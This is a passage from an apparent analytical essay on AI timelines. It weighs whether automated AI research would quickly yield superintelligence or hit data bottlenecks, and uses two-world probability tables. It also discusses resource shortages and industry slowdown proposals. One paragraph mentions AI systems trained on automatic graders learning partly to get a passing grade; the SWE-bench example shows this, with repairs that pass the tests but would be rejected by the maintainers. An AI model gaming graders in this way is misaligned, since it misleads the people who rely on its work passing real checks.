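Even Davidson, who expects automated research to solve most of the remaining problems, has doubts about this stage. His *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) points out that coding data is abundant, but much less data demonstrates good research taste. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to build training data for most parts of a researcher's job, for example by recording researchers' screens. He thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

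Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. That would make experiments far easier and good ideas more valuable than good execution, but Lambert doesn't think the resulting models would be dramatically different in nature.

### Would automated researchers solve the rest?

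Tadepalli points out that METR's report on Anthropic, which moved many forecasts in November, contains no evidence about what would happen after AI took over AI research, if it does. People with long timelines usually expect the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to TED-AI to depend on something outside AI companies, such as collecting data in other fields. Nothing in the report should change their minds about that. Tadepalli finds it plausible that hard-to-check tasks will hold AI back, but hasn't studied the question closely enough to take a side.

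Davidson treats the report as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, but this doesn't answer Tadepalli. Davidson measures capability in the feedback loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the loop could be very strong on that measure while AI's judgement in other fields lagged far behind.

Davidson gives a better answer in the Forethought article by distinguishing a trained AI from the method used to train it. A network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, produced expert players of both. The transformer was developed for text and also works for images and sound. Automated researchers would therefore need to find a method that lets AI learn a new job from about as much experience as a person needs, rather than teach it every job themselves.

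They could develop such a method on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as those in specialised accounting software, online games and old government computer systems. If it worked on all of these, it would probably work in offices too.

AI would still need some experience of each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Companies might refuse to share such valuable data, but he expects many to accept deals in which the resulting AI works only for them. He guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

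Davidson accepts that data problems would slow the explosion itself. AI learns today's methods from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people, and no such material would exist for methods that AI had just invented. But he thinks every stage would slow by about the same proportion. If each advance took 50% longer, advances that would have taken 6, 5 and 4 months would take 9, 7.5 and 6 months, so progress would still accelerate. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

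This depends on the handicap staying constant. In the last section's example, where r is 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before. If the handicap grew by about 12% with each doubling, it would cancel the acceleration.

### The case for a bottleneck

The fullest argument against Davidson's view is in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), which came out four months before his article. The paper argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for AI to practise most jobs. An AI that learns more from each example would still need examples to learn from.

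Coding is an exception because the programs on the internet are the work itself. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. No public archive records, step by step, how people raised money for a company or negotiated with an armed group.

Companies could try to simulate the missing practice. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training by playing huge numbers of games against itself. But chess has exact rules, and Reed argues that no simulation can show how customers, rivals or voters will react to something new, because that information doesn't exist until somebody tries it. Reed spends weeks planning for a 12-hour board game called Twilight Imperium, and the plan is usually useless within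 about five minutes because the other players do something unexpected.

Davidson suggests that AI could also build its own graders by writing tests and detailed marking criteria for tasks it does badly. Reed doubts that graders will be good enough, and cites a finding about SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that pass automatic graders, even though automatic grading should be relatively easy in software. An AI trained with such a grader learns partly to do the work and partly to get a passing grade.

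Patel replied to a similar objection, that most of the difficulty in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel thinks good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Another is whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. These tests would be hard to pass by memorising answers. But they measure how well an AI learns when the rules are fixed or the evidence is already available, and neither is true of Reed's examples.

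Reed's argument is more convincing about superintelligence than about TED-AI. People face the same shortage of practice. Even experienced founders have raised money only a few times, yet some become very good at it. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could do the same, and its copies could pool their experience. But to be far better than any human, it might need more feedback than it could get quickly, since some feedback, such as the results of a two-year drug trial, takes years no matter who designs the trial.

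Physical work adds another delay, but only to milestones that include it. TED-AI and superintelligence are both defined by cognitive tasks, so neither depends on robots. Forecasts of full automation often include physical work, and so does Greenblatt's later milestone, which covers factories and mines.

### Why Erdil says 2040 and Patel says 2030

Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would be better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. He now works at Google DeepMind, and told Patel that he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI can improve itself explosively with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data.

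For that to happen, AI would have to use those resources far more efficiently, and the feedback loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before fading. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that this will happen, and gave it a 10-20% chance over the next three years. The estimates of r in the last section give some support for his caution, since many have ranges that include values both above and below 1.

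Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. He also expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates, with the data problem among the first to be solved. Erdil, however, sees the limited supply of data as a reason to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion.

Patel's view used to be closer to Erdil's. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he had argued for a year and a half that AI was much less useful because it couldn't learn on the job. By 13 November, he expected AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought this could plausibly happen in 2027.

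Progress in mathematics was one reason, and evidence from AI companies was another. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most heavily increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Spending is a poor measure of results, but researchers probably wouldn't use the agents this much if they weren't helping.

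Patel still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything. For example, GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But it is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, including things nobody specifically set out to improve. If automated research produces as much progress in a single year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6, he expects AI to become as generally capable as people.

This is the strongest version of the argument because it works even if skill at research doesn't resemble skill at video editing. But it depends on the next jump being as broad as the last. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6, companies also had far more compute, huge numbers of users and a growing supply of training data from human experts, and an intelligence explosion inside a data centre would have less of all three.

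### Two possible worlds

To see how this dispute affects a timeline distribution, suppose a forecaster considers two possible worlds. In a "transfer world", automated research quickly produces the skills AI still lacks. In a "bottleneck world", AI still has to acquire most of them slowly, through real work. The forecaster averages the forecasts for the two worlds, weighted by how likely each world seems.

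| | Superintelligence by the end of 2029 | After 2040, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer world | 80% | 2% |
| Bottleneck world | 10% | 50% |
| Forecast if both worlds are equally likely | 45% | 26% |
| Forecast if the transfer world is 75% likely | 62.5% | 14% |

With equal weights, the chance of a date by 2029 is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%, and the chance of one after 2040 is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 50% = 26%. The forecaster is fairly confident about each world, but the combined forecast has both a large chance of an early date and a long tail.

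The bottleneck world accounts for 25 of that tail's 26 percentage points. Faster progress on checkable tasks can therefore raise the chance of early arrival without shrinking the tail. Suppose new results in coding raise the chance of arrival by 2029 in the transfer world from 80% to 90% and change nothing else. The overall chance of arrival by 2029 rises to 50%, but the chance of arrival after 2040 is still 26%.

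The example also helps explain Erdil's two figures. A forecaster who thought the transfer world only 14% likely would give a 20% chance by 2029 and a 43% chance after 2040, close to Erdil's forecast. To give Kokotajlo's answer of more than 50%, a forecaster would have to think the transfer world at least 57% likely. The match is rough because the dates and milestones differ slightly. Still, two people could agree completely about what would happen in each world and have medians more than a decade apart.

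### Which evidence should change the weights?

Evidence changes the weights only if it is more likely in one world than in the other. The rule is:

new weight on transfer = T × p ÷ (T × p + B × q)

T and B are the weights on the transfer and bottleneck worlds before the evidence, and p and q are the chances of seeing that evidence in each world. The table starts with equal weights, and its chances are again invented.

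| Evidence | Chance in transfer world | Chance in bottleneck world | New weight on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds at another checkable task | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| AI fails at it | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| AI succeeds at a hard-to-check task | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| AI fails at it | 40% | 80% | 33% |

Another success on a checkable task is hardly evidence for either scenario, because we would expect it in both. It would take nine or ten independent successes to shift the probabilities as much as one success on hard-to-check work. Ten records set by the same model in the same month are closer to one piece of evidence.

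An unexpected failure on a checkable task tells forecasters much more than a success does, and should change their estimates as much as a failure on a hard-to-check task. Forecasters who notice only AI's successes will miss this evidence, though such failures should be rare under either hypothesis.

Success at some checkable tasks is better evidence of transfer than success at others. A coding project that takes months may have a clear final test, but it also requires many decisions whose quality nobody can judge for weeks. If an AI had a 90% chance of succeeding at such a project in the transfer world and a 50% chance in the bottleneck world, success would raise the weight on transfer from 50% to 64%.

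Success on hard-to-check work can mislead too. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that sells AI companies practice environments for specific jobs. For example, to teach an AI to handle cross-border leveraged buyouts, a data company hires an expert to create realistic documents and spreadsheets and define the success criteria. AI companies buy thousands of these environments.

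An AI trained for the specific job in question might well succeed in either world. If its chances were 60% in one and 50% in the other, success would move the weight only from 50% to 55%. This makes the rise in Remote Labor Index scores hard to interpret, since it could reflect broader skill or more training on typical freelance projects. Success at jobs that nobody had prepared the AI for would be much stronger evidence.

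The passage of time is also evidence. If 2029 ended without superintelligence, the weight on the transfer world would fall from 50% to 18%, because in that world superintelligence would very likely have arrived by then. The chance of arrival after 2040 would rise from 26% to 47%.

### Shortages of chips, power and money

In the transfer world, the 2% chance of a date after 2040 assumes that companies can keep building, even though growth in chips, electricity and investment is likely to slow by the early 2030s.

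A chip shortage may affect the largest companies later than everyone else. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid other buyers because they earn more from each chip (Patel 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). Outbidding others protects them from the shortage only until their share of the world's compute stops growing.

Total capital spending on AI may exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. In the interview, the two Patels also discuss whether borrowing on that scale could raise interest rates, bankrupt countries that gain little from AI and cause a sovereign debt crisis. Such a crisis would stop many data centres from being built, along with the power stations and chip factories meant to supply them.

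In the transfer world, such shortages probably cause delays of years rather than decades, because better software would keep making existing chips more useful. They matter much more in the bottleneck world, where AI companies would need customers and investors to keep paying through a long period of slow learning.

### What if people choose to slow down?

A deliberate slowdown could matter more than any shortage. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

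Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), then made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had begun to act on this by delaying a training run.

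Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

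The delay would make much less difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's model gave a median effect of two to three days, though the group thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods while they wait, so the delayed model should be better than it would have been in November.

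A waiting period interferes more directly with the feedback loop. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The group's forecasting model predicts that continuing this throughout takeoff would cause a median delay of about two weeks for a SAR and four weeks for TED-AI. The delay grows because a 14-day-old model is further behind when progress is faster.

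Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Both estimates are very uncertain.

None of these measures would create a long tail. To move superintelligence from 2029 to after 2040, companies and governments would have to hold back for more than a decade. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead is far shorter than that.

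Even a small chance of such an agreement would change the tail considerably. Suppose there is a 10% chance, in either world, of an international slowdown that begins soon and prevents superintelligence until after 2040. In the transfer world, the chance of arrival after 2040 rises from 2% to about 12%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of arrival after 2040 rises from 26% to 33%, and the overall chance of arrival by 2029 falls from 45% to about 41%.

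Most of the early forecasts, including Christiano's, leave out the possibility that companies will deliberately pause AI progress. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants companies to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. If they did, superintelligence would probably arrive later than his forecast suggests, but the delay wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.
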